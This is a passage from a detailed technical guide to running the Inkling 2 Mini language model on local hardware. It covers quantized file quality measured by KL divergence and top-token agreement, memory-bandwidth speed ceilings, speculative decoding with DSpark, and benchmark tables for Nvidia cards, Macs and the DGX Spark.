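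Many agents send their own temperature with each request, which overrides the one set on the server. The agent's instructions and tool descriptions use up part of the 32,768 tokens before the user types anything.

### Where "no quantization loss" is true

According to Ollama's page for the model, there is "no quantization loss" because Thinking Machines Lab trained it in NVFP4 and released it in the same format. This is correct for the official weights, which were not rounded after training. The last four layers are in MXFP8, also as trained.

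The model might still have turned out better with 16-bit training instead of four-bit. Testing this would require a second model trained in 16 bits on the same data, which the lab's release doesn't include.

The claim also holds for exact conversions. Ollama's own builds appear to be exact, judging by their description and size. The 22.9 GB conversion that ran on an RTX 4090 and Unsloth's 24 GB file, UD-Q8_K_XL, also appear to be exact. The 16-bit format in Unsloth's file can represent every MXFP8 value exactly.

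The claim is false for the other GGUF files and for conversions to other 4-bit formats. Converting weights from one 4-bit format to another makes them less accurate without making the file smaller, because the formats allow different values. The values in NVFP4 are closer together near zero, while a simple integer format with the same maximum of 6 has even steps of about 0.86. After conversion to that format, a weight of 4 becomes 4.29 and a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.86.

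Unsloth calls its recommended file, UD-Q4_K_XL, "nearly lossless" and says that it stores the MXFP8 weights in a different 8-bit format, Q8_0. The file is 17.6 GB, close to the roughly 17.9 GB it would be if the NVFP4 experts were unchanged and everything else were stored in Q8_0, at 8.5 bits per weight. So most of the model is probably unchanged, and the savings come mainly from the parts that were in 16 bits.

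### Measuring the loss

Unsloth compared its smaller files with UD-Q8_K_XL on text from seven domains, using the same llama.cpp settings. It reports two measures of how much each smaller file's next-token probabilities differ from those of UD-Q8_K_XL.

Top-token agreement is the share of positions in the text at which both versions give the highest probability to the same token. KL divergence takes all the probabilities into account. If the original gives token i the probability p(i) and the smaller file gives it q(i), the divergence is:

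D = Σ p(i) × ln(p(i) / q(i))

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and the result is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the original gives three tokens 60%, 30% and 10%, and the smaller file gives them 50%, 38% and 12%. The divergence is about 0.02, and the top token is the same. If the original instead gives 48%, 46% and 6%, and the smaller file swaps the first two probabilities, the divergence is below 0.001, but the top token changes. Comparing only the top tokens can therefore flag a trivial difference and miss a real change in the model's confidence.

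| File | Same top token | Mean KL divergence | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UD-Q8_K_XL (reference) | 100% | 0 | 24 GB |
| UD-Q4_K_XL | 98.0% | 0.0107 | 17.63 GB |
| UD-Q4_K_M | 97.9% | 0.0108 | 16.61 GB |
| UD-IQ4_XS | 97.7% | 0.0109 | 15.73 GB |
| UD-Q3_K_XL | 96.3% | 0.0174 | 13.63 GB |
| UD-IQ3_XXS | 94.7% | 0.0269 | 11.66 GB |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 91.6% | 0.0595 | 9.14 GB |
| UD-IQ2_XXS | 90.6% | 0.0726 | 8.49 GB |
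| UD-IQ1_M | 90.2% | 0.0867 | 8.02 GB |
| UD-IQ1_S | 89.4% | 0.0911 | 7.76 GB |

Unsloth made these measurements of its own files. RigBase repeats them but misleadingly calls the reference the full 16-bit model, even though it keeps the 4-bit experts.

A divergence of 0.0107 is small. It means that, on text written by the original model, the smaller file gives each token an average (geometric mean) of about 98.9% of the probability that the original gave it. The 8.49 GB file gives 93%.

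The three 4-bit files are almost equally good. UD-IQ4_XS is 1.9 GB smaller than the recommended file, and its agreement is only 0.3 percentage points lower. On a 24 GB Mac, it fits within the default memory limit for the graphics chip, while the recommended file doesn't. However, it leaves only 1.5 GB for the context and working space.

Losses grow faster below 3 bits. The 11.66 GB file differs from the reference on 53 of every 1,000 tokens, and the 8.49 GB file on 94. The smallest file is 0.7 GB smaller still and differs on 106. Even that file is too big for an 8 GB Mac, because it would leave less than 1 GB for macOS and everything else.

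### Why agreement doesn't predict how a long task will go

If a smaller file and the original always picked their top token and disagreements were independent, a file with 98% agreement would have an even chance of departing from the original's wording within about 34 tokens. For the 8.49 GB file, it would take only 7. Over several hundred tokens, either file's answer would almost certainly differ from the original's. Agreement of 98% also doesn't mean that a file can do 98% of what the original can.

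A smaller file's output can differ from the original's without being worse. Many disagreements occur where the original gave two tokens nearly equal probability, such as "big" and "large". At the recommended temperature of 1.0, the original doesn't always choose its most likely token either, so it will often give different answers to the same question.

A few tokens matter much more than the rest. A wrong file name or a missing minus sign can make a program fail, but it lowers the agreement figure no more than a changed synonym does. The figure also compares the two versions one token at a time, with the same preceding text for both. In real use, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, and it may build on a wrong assumption for the next hour or read the error message and correct itself.

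Small losses can add up over a long task. If a programming job takes 50 steps that must all succeed, and the original model gets each one right 99% of the time, it would finish 61% of such jobs. If quantization lowered the rate to 98% per step, it would finish 36%. These rates are invented, and Unsloth's figures can't be converted into real ones.

Giving both files the same tasks and comparing how many they complete would show what the smaller one loses. The lab's 48.2% on DeepSWE is for the model as released, so a 2-bit file may not match it. The 3-bit files look like a reasonable compromise for chat or summaries, where a slightly different sentence does no harm. For long agent sessions, the official weights or a 4-bit file make sense if the machine has room for them.

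### Speeds on Nvidia and AMD graphics cards

On separate graphics cards, speed has so far depended heavily on the software. RigBase collected the results below from individual users' posts. All speeds are for writing the answer (decode).

| Hardware | File | Engine | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 3090, 24 GB | GGUF described as near-exact | modified llama.cpp, no drafting model | 152 |
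| Two RTX 3090s, 48 GB in total | 4-bit integer | modified vLLM with DSpark | 137 |
| RTX 4090, 24 GB | 13.9 GB, altered model | Xolotl | 59.7 |
| RTX 4090, 24 GB | 22.9 GB, exact | Xolotl | 57 |
| RX 9070 XT, 16 GB | 11.7 GB, 3-bit | llama.cpp on Windows | 20.8 |

The RTX 3090 is the oldest card in the table and the fastest, at 152 tokens a second. The RTX 4090 has slightly more memory bandwidth but ran the model at well under half that speed. The tests used different files and engines, so they don't show which card is better. The RigBase guide attributes the RTX 3090's speed to a patched version of llama.cpp, and similar work might make the RTX 4090 much faster.

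The 59.7 figure for the RTX 4090 is also for a modified version of the lab's model. The developer, who posts as IndrasMirror, had compressed the weights further and removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. The exact conversion is only 5% slower on the same card, so the smaller file's main advantage is about 9 GB more memory for context.

NVFP4 doesn't make either card faster. According to *Nex N2 mini NVFP4 GGUF*, the documentation for a version of another model, llama.cpp can calculate directly in that format only on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the RTX 50 series. Older cards can run NVFP4 files, but no faster than ordinary 4-bit ones.

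A user called Tech2wild converted the weights to 4-bit integers and ran them on the pair of RTX 3090s, using a version of vLLM adapted to that generation of cards. RigBase's *Can 2x RTX 3090 run Inkling 2 Mini?* (2026) reports that this machine reached 89.8 tokens a second without the drafting model, DSpark. With DSpark it reached 119 in one test and 136.6 in another, about a third to a half faster. Turning off direct transfers between the cards over the NVLink connector reduced the speed with DSpark to 100.5.

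Two cards didn't beat the best single-card result, partly because they have to keep exchanging data while they work on the same token. The second card does add memory for much longer contexts.

Tuning helps on expensive hardware too. Rogge let a coding agent spend an afternoon experimenting with the settings on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory. Over 46 valid test runs, the agent raised single-user speed from 136 to 190.6 tokens a second.

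The AMD result probably reflects a software problem. It comes from an issue that a user filed with llama.cpp soon after the release. On the same RX 9070 XT, Qwen3.8-27B ran at 25.6 tokens a second, even though it uses all 27 billion parameters for every token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts with about 3 billion active parameters, reached 142 tokens a second. Inkling 2 Mini's repeated layers make it slower than that model, but they can't explain a sevenfold gap. The card also processed prompts slowly, at 403 tokens a second, so an 8,000-token prompt would take about 20 seconds before the answer began.

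## What limits the speed, and how fast it runs on Macs

Memory bandwidth limits decode, and computing power limits prefill. Apple introduced the M3 Max, a laptop chip, in 2023. uncsoft's *Key Findings*, a summary of community benchmarks on Macs, gives its memory bandwidth as 400 GB a second. The Mini uses 5.4 billion weights per token, counting repeats. At about 4.5 bits each, they come to 3 GB, which the M3 Max needs 7.6 milliseconds to read. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 10.8 billion operations. RigBase lists an M3 Max that processed a 4,096-token prompt at 921 tokens a second, so the chip can do the arithmetic for one token in about 1.1 milliseconds. During decode, its arithmetic units are therefore idle most of the time while the chip reads weights from memory.

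During prefill, the chip can read each weight once and use it for many tokens. The engine in Anand's setup, for example, processes prompts in chunks of 4,096 tokens. Reading the whole model for one chunk, with the middle layers read three times, would take the M3 Max less than 0.1 seconds. The 4,096-token prompt took 4.4 seconds to process, so reading weights accounted for very little of that time.

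EXO Labs, which makes software for running models on people's own machines, took advantage of this by connecting a Mac Studio to a DGX Spark, as Willison describes in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*. The Spark read the prompt, and the Mac, which has more memory bandwidth, wrote the answer. With a small Llama model and a prompt of 8,192 tokens, this setup gave a 2.8-fold speed-up.

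### The ceiling on decode speed

If the chip did nothing but read weights, its decode speed would be:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

The speed charts in the lab's announcement use this formula and assume 16-bit weights and a bandwidth of 614 GB a second. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) gives the same bandwidth figure for a 14-inch MacBook Pro with an M5 Max and 40 graphics cores. At two bytes per weight, the Mini's 5.4 billion weight activations come to 10.8 GB per token, and 614 / 10.8 is about 57 tokens a second.

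The charts assume 16-bit weights to compare all models equally, but nobody needs to run the Mini that way, since the lab released it mostly in 4-bit. At 16 bits, Qwen3.8-27B would reach 11 tokens a second, with 27 billion weights to read per token. The Mini would be five times as fast, which is a reasonable guide to how much less it has to read, but neither speed is a forecast for a real Mac.

If every weight were stored at 4.5 bits, the same chip would read 3.04 GB per token and run the Mini at 202 tokens a second at most. This limit is idealised because it assumes that the chip always reads at full bandwidth and reads only the weights.

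The released weights fall between the two. The parts outside the experts are stored in 16 bits, and every token uses all of them but only a few of the experts. From the parameter counts, these parts hold about 2.3 billion of the 5.4 billion weights used per token. They account for 4.7 GB of the roughly 6.5 GB that the chip reads per token, which gives a ceiling of about 94 tokens a second. Shrinking them therefore improves speed more than it reduces file size. Unsloth's recommended 4-bit file is only 12% smaller than the official weights, but if it stores everything outside the experts in 8 bits, as its size suggests, the chip reads about 4.3 GB per token and the ceiling rises to about 142 tokens a second.

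The same calculation for other Mac chips gives these ceilings, in tokens a second:

| Chip | Bandwidth | All weights in 16 bits | Weights as released | All weights at 4.5 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M5 | 153 GB/s | 14 | 24 | 50 |
| M4 Pro | 273 GB/s | 25 | 42 | 90 |
| M5 Pro | 307 GB/s | 28 | 47 | 101 |
| M3 Max | 400 GB/s | 37 | 61 | 132 |
| M5 Max (40 graphics cores) | 614 GB/s | 57 | 94 | 202 |

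More memory doesn't raise any of these numbers. A plain M5 with 32 GB can hold the model, but it has a quarter of the M5 Max's bandwidth.

The ceiling also falls as a conversation gets longer, because the chip has to read the KV cache as well as the weights. At the upper limit of 80 KB per token of context, 32,000 tokens add 2.6 GB, nearly as much as the weights take at 4.5 bits. The M5 Max's ceiling would drop from 202 to about 110 tokens a second. Other models slow down too. In AI-Radar's *Inference Benchmarks*, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max generated only 6.8 tokens a second at a context of about 65,000 tokens.

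### Why "3.4 billion active" is misleading

The chip has to fetch the middle layers' weights from memory again for each loop, because they don't fit in the fast memory inside the chip. One pass through those layers uses about a billion weights, which take up more than half a gigabyte even at 4.5 bits each. The count of 3.4 billion active parameters leaves out these repeated reads, so it is the wrong number for estimating speed. The lab's charts include them.

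Putting 3.4 billion into the formula would give 90 tokens a second instead of 57 at 16 bits, and 321 instead of 202 at 4.5 bits, both 59% too high. Loops increase the arithmetic by the same proportion, so the 3.4 billion count is just as misleading for estimating prefill speed.

The fairest comparison is with ordinary mixture-of-experts models that use about 3 billion parameters per token. RigBase's *Apple M5 Max 48GB (40c, oMLX oQ4e + Lightning MTP)* (2026) lists 177 tokens a second for a 4-bit version of one such model, Ornith 1.5 35B-A3B. If speed depended only on the number of weights used, the Mini would run at about 98 tokens a second in the same setup. On an M3 Max, AI-Radar reports 80.3 tokens a second for a Qwen model of this type with a much older version of oMLX. The Mini reached 59.5 to 74.5 on that chip with a newer version and a drafting model.

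### How speculative decoding works

Since the arithmetic units are mostly idle during decode, the chip could check several tokens for little more than the cost of one. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, describe it in these steps:

1. A small drafting model proposes the next few tokens.
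2. The main model processes all of them in one pass, as it would a short prompt, and computes its own probabilities for each position.
3. The engine goes through the proposals from left to right and accepts or rejects each one.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and picks a replacement using the main model's probabilities. If it accepts everything, the main model adds one more token.

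Every step therefore produces at least one token, even if the first guess is wrong.

The rule for accepting tokens keeps the drafting model from changing what the main model would write, so a poor drafting model slows the answer down without making it worse. If the drafting model gave a token probability q and the main model gives it p, the engine accepts it with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. Suppose the only possible tokens are A and B. The drafting model gives A 80% and B 20%, and the main model gives A 60% and B 40%. The engine accepts a proposed A 75% of the time, so A appears in 80% × 75% = 60% of cases. It accepts every proposed B, which is 20% of cases, and replaces each rejected A with B, which is another 20%, so B appears in 40% of cases and both probabilities match the main model's.

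Let a be the chance that the engine accepts a proposed token, and k the number of tokens proposed. One token is certain, another follows if the first proposal is right, a third if the first two are right, and so on. The average number of tokens per step is:

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

In Anand's setup, the drafting model proposes seven tokens per step. If the engine accepts each with 80% probability, a step produces (1 − 0.8⁸) / 0.2, or about 4.2 tokens on average. Doubling the draft to 14 tokens would raise this only to 4.8, because the engine can use a drafted token only if it has accepted all the earlier ones.

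The formula assumes that each acceptance is independent of the others, but in practice acceptances come in runs. The model's output is easy to predict while it repeats a variable name or closes a set of brackets, and harder to predict when it could continue in several ways.

The speed-up is smaller than the number of tokens per step because drafting also takes time. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026), a study of drafting on graphics chips, describes the trade-off as progress from accepted tokens against the work of producing the proposals. Leviathan and colleagues measured speed-ups of two to three times on an 11-billion-parameter translation and summarisation model.

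### Where DSpark comes from

The drafting model that Thinking Machines Lab ships with the Mini uses a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) published the design in *DSpark*, along with the code for training such models. RadixArk's *Inkling-Small DSpark speculator* applies the same design to another Thinking Machines Lab model.

Older drafting models generate drafts one token at a time, so longer drafts take longer to produce. Other designs predict all the tokens at once, which is quick but leads to combinations that don't fit together. If the text could continue with "of course" or "no problem", such a model may propose "of problem", because it chooses each word independently. DSpark predicts the whole draft at once, then runs a very small component over it from left to right. Once that component has picked "of", it raises the probability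 of "course" and lowers that of "problem".

DSpark also estimates how likely the main model is to accept each proposed token. The engine can use these estimates to cut doubtful tokens from the end of a draft before the main model checks them.

Cheng and colleagues tested the design with seven-token drafts. With Qwen3-4B as the main model, it produced an average of 5.6 tokens per step on mathematics, 5.1 on code and 3.5 in chat, including the token the main model adds. The formula gives acceptance rates of about 87% for code and 74% for chat. Code is more predictable, so a programming session should run faster than a conversation on the same Mac.

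### Why drafting helps the Mini less

Leviathan and colleagues assume that the main model can check several tokens as quickly as one. That is nearly true of a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, because the chip reads the same weights either way. It is much less true of the Mini, which uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token. Different tokens can use different experts, so checking several tokens usually means reading more weights.

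If the router chose experts evenly and independently, checking eight tokens would involve about 52 different experts in each layer, compared with 8 for a single token. With the official weights, the chip would read about 16.6 GB per step instead of 6.5 GB. The table applies this to an M5 Max, assuming acceptance rates like those of Qwen3-4B. It leaves out the time the drafting model needs.

| Tokens drafted per step | Ceiling for code | Ceiling for chat |
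| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94 tokens a second | 94 tokens a second |
| 3 | 177 | 145 |
| 7 | 190 | 129 |

Seven-token drafts roughly double the speed on code, even though each step produces about five tokens. In chat, a draft of three is faster than a draft of seven, because with seven the chip loads many experts to check tokens that the engine then rejects. Real routers often send neighbouring tokens to some of the same experts, so the chip loads fewer experts than this estimate assumes. Still, the estimate is in line with results from the pair of RTX 3090s, where DSpark raised the speed by a third to a half.

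A dense 27-billion-parameter model starts out much slower than the Mini but gains more from a good drafting model, which narrows the Mini's theoretical lead.

### Speeds on Macs

RigBase has collected the following results for Macs. The last two rows are EXO Labs' own figures, and the others come from independent users. All drafting in the independent tests uses oMLX's Lightning MTP feature.

| Chip and memory | File | Engine | Context | Drafting | Decode, tokens a second | Prefill, tokens a second |
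| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M5 Pro Mac mini, 64 GB | IQ4_NL, 4-bit | llama.cpp | 512 | No | 29.95 | not given |
| M4 Pro, 48 GB | oQ4e, 4-bit | oMLX | 1,000 | Yes | 40.6 | not given |
| M3 Max, 128 GB | oQ4e, 4-bit | oMLX | 1,000 | Yes | 59.5 | 859 |
| M3 Max, 128 GB | oQ4e, 4-bit | oMLX | 4,000 | Yes | 74.5 | 921 |
| M5 Ultra Mac Studio, 96 GB | oQ8e, 8-bit | oMLX | 4,000 | Yes | 83.4 | 3,225 |
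| M5 Ultra Mac Studio, 96 GB | oQ8e, 8-bit | oMLX | 32,000 | Yes | 56.2 | 2,968 |
| M5 Max MacBook Pro, 48 GB | not stated | EXO, unreleased | not stated | DSpark | 125 | 1,750 |
| M5 Ultra Mac Studio, 96 GB | not stated | EXO, unreleased | not stated | DSpark | 210 | 3,620 |

The M3 Max result is the most useful one for a laptop buyer. RigBase names only the chip, but Apple sold the M3 Max only in the MacBook Pro, so this is an independent measurement on a laptop. The laptop had 128 GB of memory, far more than the roughly 20 GB the model used at its peak.

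That machine generated text faster with 4,000 tokens of context than with 1,000, even though a larger cache should slow it down. RigBase suggests that the engine accepted more of the drafted tokens on the longer prompt. The benchmark text was Python code, so both speeds may be higher than in ordinary conversation.

The M5 Pro's measured 29.95 tokens a second is only about 30% of that chip's ceiling at 4.5 bits. Software is the likely reason, because the test used llama.cpp without drafting soon after the release. The M4 Pro has less bandwidth but ran a 4-bit version at 40.6 tokens a second with oMLX. Scaling that result by bandwidth gives an estimate of about 46 for the M5 Pro, which is probably closer than the measured speed to what an M5 Pro MacBook would get with oMLX.

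Ordinary models already run much faster on the M5 Pro. RigBase's *Apple M5 Pro 20-core 64GB (oMLX oQ6e + MTP)* (2026) reports that a 6-bit version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, run with drafting, writes 85 tokens a second after a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. Someone who cares more about speed than answer quality might prefer such a model.

On the M5 Ultra, increasing the context from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens added 5.8 milliseconds to the time it takes to generate each token. Apple's earlier Ultra chips had twice the bandwidth of the Max. If the M5 Ultra does too, reading the extra cache accounts for less than a third of the slowdown. The rest may come from the engine's attention code or from less successful drafts, and better software could reduce some of it.

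Running several requests at once modestly increases the total speed. The M3 Max generated a combined 98 tokens a second for four requests, or about 25 for each. Different requests need different experts, so they can share only some of the weights the chip reads. Four agents working in parallel would finish sooner than if they ran in turn, but each would feel slow.

### What EXO Labs reported

EXO Labs announced its speeds on the day the model was released and said it had worked with Thinking Machines Lab. It got access to the model the Wednesday before, had it running at 30 tokens a second within three hours, and reached 210 a day later. The company credited code written for the Mini's architecture and better use of DSpark, including drafts whose length adapts to the text.

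The posts don't give the bits per weight or the context length, or name a public version of the software. EXO described the engine as upcoming. RigBase searched EXO's blog and benchmark site on 21 November and found no write-up. Its guide of 25 November still treats both speeds as vendor claims that no outsider has measured. There has been no sign since then of a public release or of anyone reproducing the figures.

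EXO's speeds are physically plausible. On an M5 Max, 125 tokens a second is above the ceiling of 94 for the official weights without drafting, but EXO used drafting, which raises the ceiling well above 125. Public software can also reach speeds of this order on the same chip, since the ordinary model with 3 billion active parameters ran at 177 tokens a second.

The larger gap is on the M5 Ultra, where EXO reported 210 tokens a second and the independent test reached at most 83.4 with an 8-bit file. Going from 8.5 to 4.5 bits per weight would almost halve the amount of data to read, and could raise 83.4 to about 158 if bandwidth were the only limit. Faster code and better drafting would have to account for the rest of the gap. The two prefill speeds differ by only 12%, which is consistent with most of EXO's advantage coming from the file and the drafting, since neither helps much with reading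 a prompt.

So 125 is a believable peak for an M5 Max MacBook Pro, probably on text that is easy to predict. It is a poor basis for buying one, because buyers can't install the engine that produced it, and a long coding session would have a larger cache and some text that the drafting model predicts badly.

### How long a user waits

The table shows the waiting times at these speeds for a 32,000-token prompt (about 48 pages of a contract) and a 5,000-token answer.

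| Machine | Reading the prompt | Writing the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M5 Pro Mac mini, llama.cpp | unknown | 167 seconds |
| M4 Pro, oMLX | unknown | 123 seconds |
| M3 Max, oMLX | 35 seconds | 67 to 84 seconds |
| M5 Ultra, oMLX | 11 seconds | 89 seconds |
| M5 Max, EXO's figures | 18 seconds | 40 seconds |
| M5 Ultra, EXO's figures | 9 seconds | 24 seconds |

Only the M5 Ultra's times with oMLX are based on a measurement at this prompt length. The M3 Max appears to write faster than the M5 Ultra because its speeds come from much shorter prompts and a 4-bit file. If longer prompts slowed it as much as they slowed the M5 Ultra, its answer would take at least about 100 seconds. If EXO's peak speeds also came from short prompts, its times are probably too short.

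At 921 tokens a second, the M3 Max would take about two and a half minutes to process the 200-page contract, then about a second to give one date from it. Prefill usually slows down on long texts, so the real wait would be longer. Follow-up questions are much quicker if the engine keeps the KV cache, because it then only has to process the new question.

The 5,000 tokens include the model's reasoning. At the default high effort, a user may wait more than a minute for a two-paragraph answer.

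### Heat and battery

No published test covers how long a MacBook can sustain these speeds with Inkling 2 Mini, how hot it gets or how quickly its battery drains. The M3 Max listing includes no power figure. The Mac mini and Mac Studio are desktops with far more room for cooling than a MacBook, and the M5 Ultra is available only in the Mac Studio that Apple (2026) announced in August.

Short benchmarks barely measure how heat affects speed. When Apple tested other models on an M5 MacBook Pro, it generated only 128 tokens after each prompt, which takes a few seconds, while a coding agent may keep the graphics chip busy for an hour. A hot chip lowers its clock speed, which should slow prefill more than decode, since decode depends mainly on memory. A MacBook Air has no fan, so it would probably slow down sooner than a MacBook Pro.

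Battery life can only be estimated roughly, using figures from other models. uncsoft reports 0.54 joules per token on the M4 Pro and, from a single run, 0.16 on the M5 Pro. At the higher figure, a 5,000-token answer would use 0.75 watt-hours, or about 1% of a 14-inch MacBook Pro's 72 watt-hour battery. The Mini may use more energy than those models because of its loops, and the screen and the rest of the laptop also need power.

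Occasional questions on battery power should therefore be no problem. During continuous work, if the whole laptop drew 50 watts, the 14-inch model would last about an hour and a half, and the 16-inch model, with its 100 watt-hour battery, would last two hours. Running an agent through a long flight would probably require a power socket, though no one has measured this yet.

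## Running it on a DGX Spark

A DGX Spark has no battery, so it is no use on a plane. The 128 GB version could hold the official weights six times over, but its memory is slow. The GB10 chip reads about 273 GB a second, the same as an M4 Pro and less than half as much as the fastest M5 Max.

Independent users have got more than 100 tokens a second from the Spark. None of the independent Mac results that RigBase lists is that high, even on the M5 Ultra. Based on bandwidth alone, the Spark should generate text at about the speed of an M4 Pro, which reached 40.6 tokens a second. Software explains most of the difference.

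### Engines built for servers

As of late November, Ollama couldn't run the Mini on the Spark. The usual choices there are vLLM and SGLang, which are designed to serve many people at once. In its guide to the Spark, vLLM (2026) describes the main features: controls for memory, the KV cache and batching (processing several requests together), and an interface in OpenAI's format.

This design has a drawback for a single user. *Day 11｜地端 AI 三大推論引擎綜合評測，同場加映神秘嘉賓* (ivanusto, 2026) compared three engines on one Spark using gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI. TensorRT-LLM is Nvidia's own engine.

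| One request at a time | llama.cpp | vLLM | TensorRT-LLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefill, 8,192-token prompt (tokens a second) | 1,852 | 3,548 | 6,278 |
| Decode (tokens a second) | 60.6 | 34.3 | 32.3 |
| Decode as a share of the bandwidth ceiling | 80% | 45% | 43% |

llama.cpp wrote almost twice as fast as the other two. ivanusto's explanation is that vLLM and TensorRT-LLM have fixed overheads from their serving machinery, and a lone request has to bear all of them. On prompts the order reverses, and vLLM was about twice as fast as llama.cpp. So an untuned vLLM is a slow way to get a long story from a short question, but a good way to ask about a long document.

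### Whether the chip calculates in NVFP4

Nvidia designed its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB10, to multiply NVFP4 numbers directly. On a Mac, the inference engine has to convert the weights to a wider format first. The difference matters mainly for prefill, since decode speed depends on memory bandwidth.

It's less clear how much the software on a Spark uses this ability. *DGX Spark*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, claims that the GB10 lacks a conversion instruction found in other Blackwell chips, so NVFP4 code will never compile for it. "Never" is probably too strong, since programmers can often replace a missing instruction with several slower ones. But a Spark may run an NVFP4 file without multiplying in NVFP4, because the engine can convert the weights first.

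The same post shows how much chip-specific code can matter. An 8-bit version of Qwen3.5-35B ran at 13.3 tokens a second with a standard vLLM image and at 48.6 with code compiled for the GB10.

Four-bit weights help on a Spark. In *Qwen3.8-27B on DGX Spark using vllm*, a user found that the NVFP4 version of a dense model generated text 30 to 34% faster than the 8-bit version with 16 prompts at once. Having less data to read could account for all of that gain.

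### How Anand reached 101 tokens a second

Anand's 27 November account of tuning the Mini on this hardware is the most detailed. Anand wanted to run the Mini faster on one GB10 machine while staying with vLLM, keeping a context limit of 131,072 tokens, and leaving a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, in memory. The second model was idle during the measurements.

After a few days of work, the Mini generated 101 tokens a second for one request and a combined 195.7 tokens a second for four. With a 32,000-token prompt, the first token appeared after 9.7 seconds.

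The best baseline is a launch-week result on RigBase from Tech2wild, who also ran the model on two RTX 3090s. Tech2wild's Spark generated 47.7 tokens a second with vLLM and DSpark. Anand later used Tech2wild's benchmark, so if the 47.7 figure came from the same prompts, vLLM's speed on this machine roughly doubled within a week.

Anand made five changes, covering four areas:

- **vLLM's settings.** These include how much memory the engine reserves and how many tokens it processes at once.
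- **Speculative decoding.** Anand's setup uses seven-token drafts.
- **CUDA graphs.** A graphics chip runs a model as a long series of small programs, called kernels, and the processor normally has to start each one. A CUDA graph records the series so that the chip can replay it in one go. The Mini makes 48 layer passes per step, so it has a lot of starting to save.
- **The kernels for the experts.** Code written for large batches can be inefficient when there are only eight tokens to check, spread over many experts.

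Two other setups are slightly faster for a single request on the same benchmark, according to Anand. One uses the TensorFold engine, which Tech2wild adapted to the Mini, and the other uses SGLang with settings that a user called knapcio published.

| Setup on one GB10 | Engine | Decode, one request (tokens a second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tech2wild, launch week | vLLM | 47.7 |
| Anand | vLLM | 101 |
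| Tech2wild | TensorFold | 105.5 |
| knapcio | SGLang | 112.0 |

The last three are within 11% of each other, so tuning now matters much more than the choice of engine. With four requests at once, Anand's setup is faster than both of Tech2wild's.

### How much of the speed comes from drafting

With the official weights, the chip reads about 6.5 GB per token. Its memory bandwidth is 273 GB a second, so it could write at most 42 tokens a second without a drafting model. At least 59 of Anand's 101 tokens a second must therefore come from drafting. Even if every weight took only 4.5 bits, the limit without drafting would be 90 tokens a second.

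The true contribution of drafting is probably larger, because no engine reaches the ceiling. If vLLM reached 45% of the ceiling with the Mini, as it did in ivanusto's test, it would write only 19 tokens a second without drafting.

It's also possible to estimate how well the drafts are working. If the router chose experts evenly, checking eight tokens would mean reading 16.6 GB, which the GB10 could do 16 times a second. Reaching 101 tokens a second would then take about six tokens per step out of a possible eight, more than the 5.1 DSpark achieved on code with another model. More likely, neighbouring tokens share some experts, so the chip reads less. At 5.1 tokens per step, it would have time to read at most 13.8 GB per step.

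Nvidia has tested DSpark on a 64 GB Spark with its own Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an ordinary mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Reports Nemotron Speed Gains With DSpark on DGX Spark* (2026) reports that drafting raised the speed on programming problems from 73.4 to 126.9 tokens a second. In two broader tests, the speed rose from about 73 to between 105 and 109. These were short runs of one request with at most 128 tokens of output, according to *TensorRT Edge-LLM으로 DGX Spark에서 Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 실행하기* (2026).

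Nvidia's gain was at most 1.73-fold, while the Mini's must be at least 2.4-fold if Anand's setup keeps the official weights. The difference in text may partly explain the gap. Another reason is that, with the Mini, over 70% of what the chip reads for a single token lies outside the experts, and the chip reads that part only once per draft, however many tokens it checks.

### Very long prompts

Tech2wild also tried prompts that no 32 GB Mac could hold. The first two rows differ only in whether the KV cache used 8 or 16 bits per number. The reading times are calculated from the prefill speeds.

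| Prompt | KV cache | Prefill (tokens a second) | Time to read the prompt | Decode (tokens a second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 199,989 tokens | 8-bit | 1,693 | 2 minutes | 47.2 |
| 199,989 tokens | 16-bit | 1,680 | 2 minutes | 28.3 |
| 949,953 tokens | 8-bit | 598 | 26 minutes | 18.4 |

The 8-bit cache makes writing two thirds faster at 200,000 tokens but hardly affects prefill.

With the longest prompt, the user waits nearly half an hour for the first word, which might be acceptable for a job left running overnight. At the speed in the first row, the 200-page contract would take about 80 seconds. It has 133,000 tokens, slightly over Anand's limit of 131,072, so that user would have to raise the limit or drop a few pages.

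### Serving several requests

When several people use one machine, vLLM processes their requests together. At each step, it passes the tokens from all active requests through the model as a group, so the chip reads the weights once for the whole group. A new request can join at the next step without waiting for earlier answers to finish.

With four requests at once, each of Anand's users would get about 49 tokens a second, half the speed of one user alone. Total speed almost doubles rather than quadrupling because different requests need different experts. Each request has up to eight tokens to check, so four have up to 32. By the same even-routing estimate, 32 tokens would use about 112 of the 128 experts in each layer, compared with 52 for one request. The chip would read 1.8 times as much data to check four times as many tokens, which would make total speed 2.2 times as high, compared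 with the 1.9 times Anand measured.

A long prompt from one person can hold up everyone else's answers. Splitting the prompt into chunks lets the engine add a few tokens to those answers between chunks. In Anand's setup, a 32,000-token prompt becomes eight chunks that each take about 1.2 seconds to process, so the other users would see their text stutter for about ten seconds instead of stopping.

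Memory is the other limit. Anand's setup occupies 46 GB, or 36% of the machine's memory. The weights leave roughly 26 GB of that for the cache and working space, which is room for around 300,000 tokens at 80 KB per token. That is enough for two users to fill their contexts completely, but not four.

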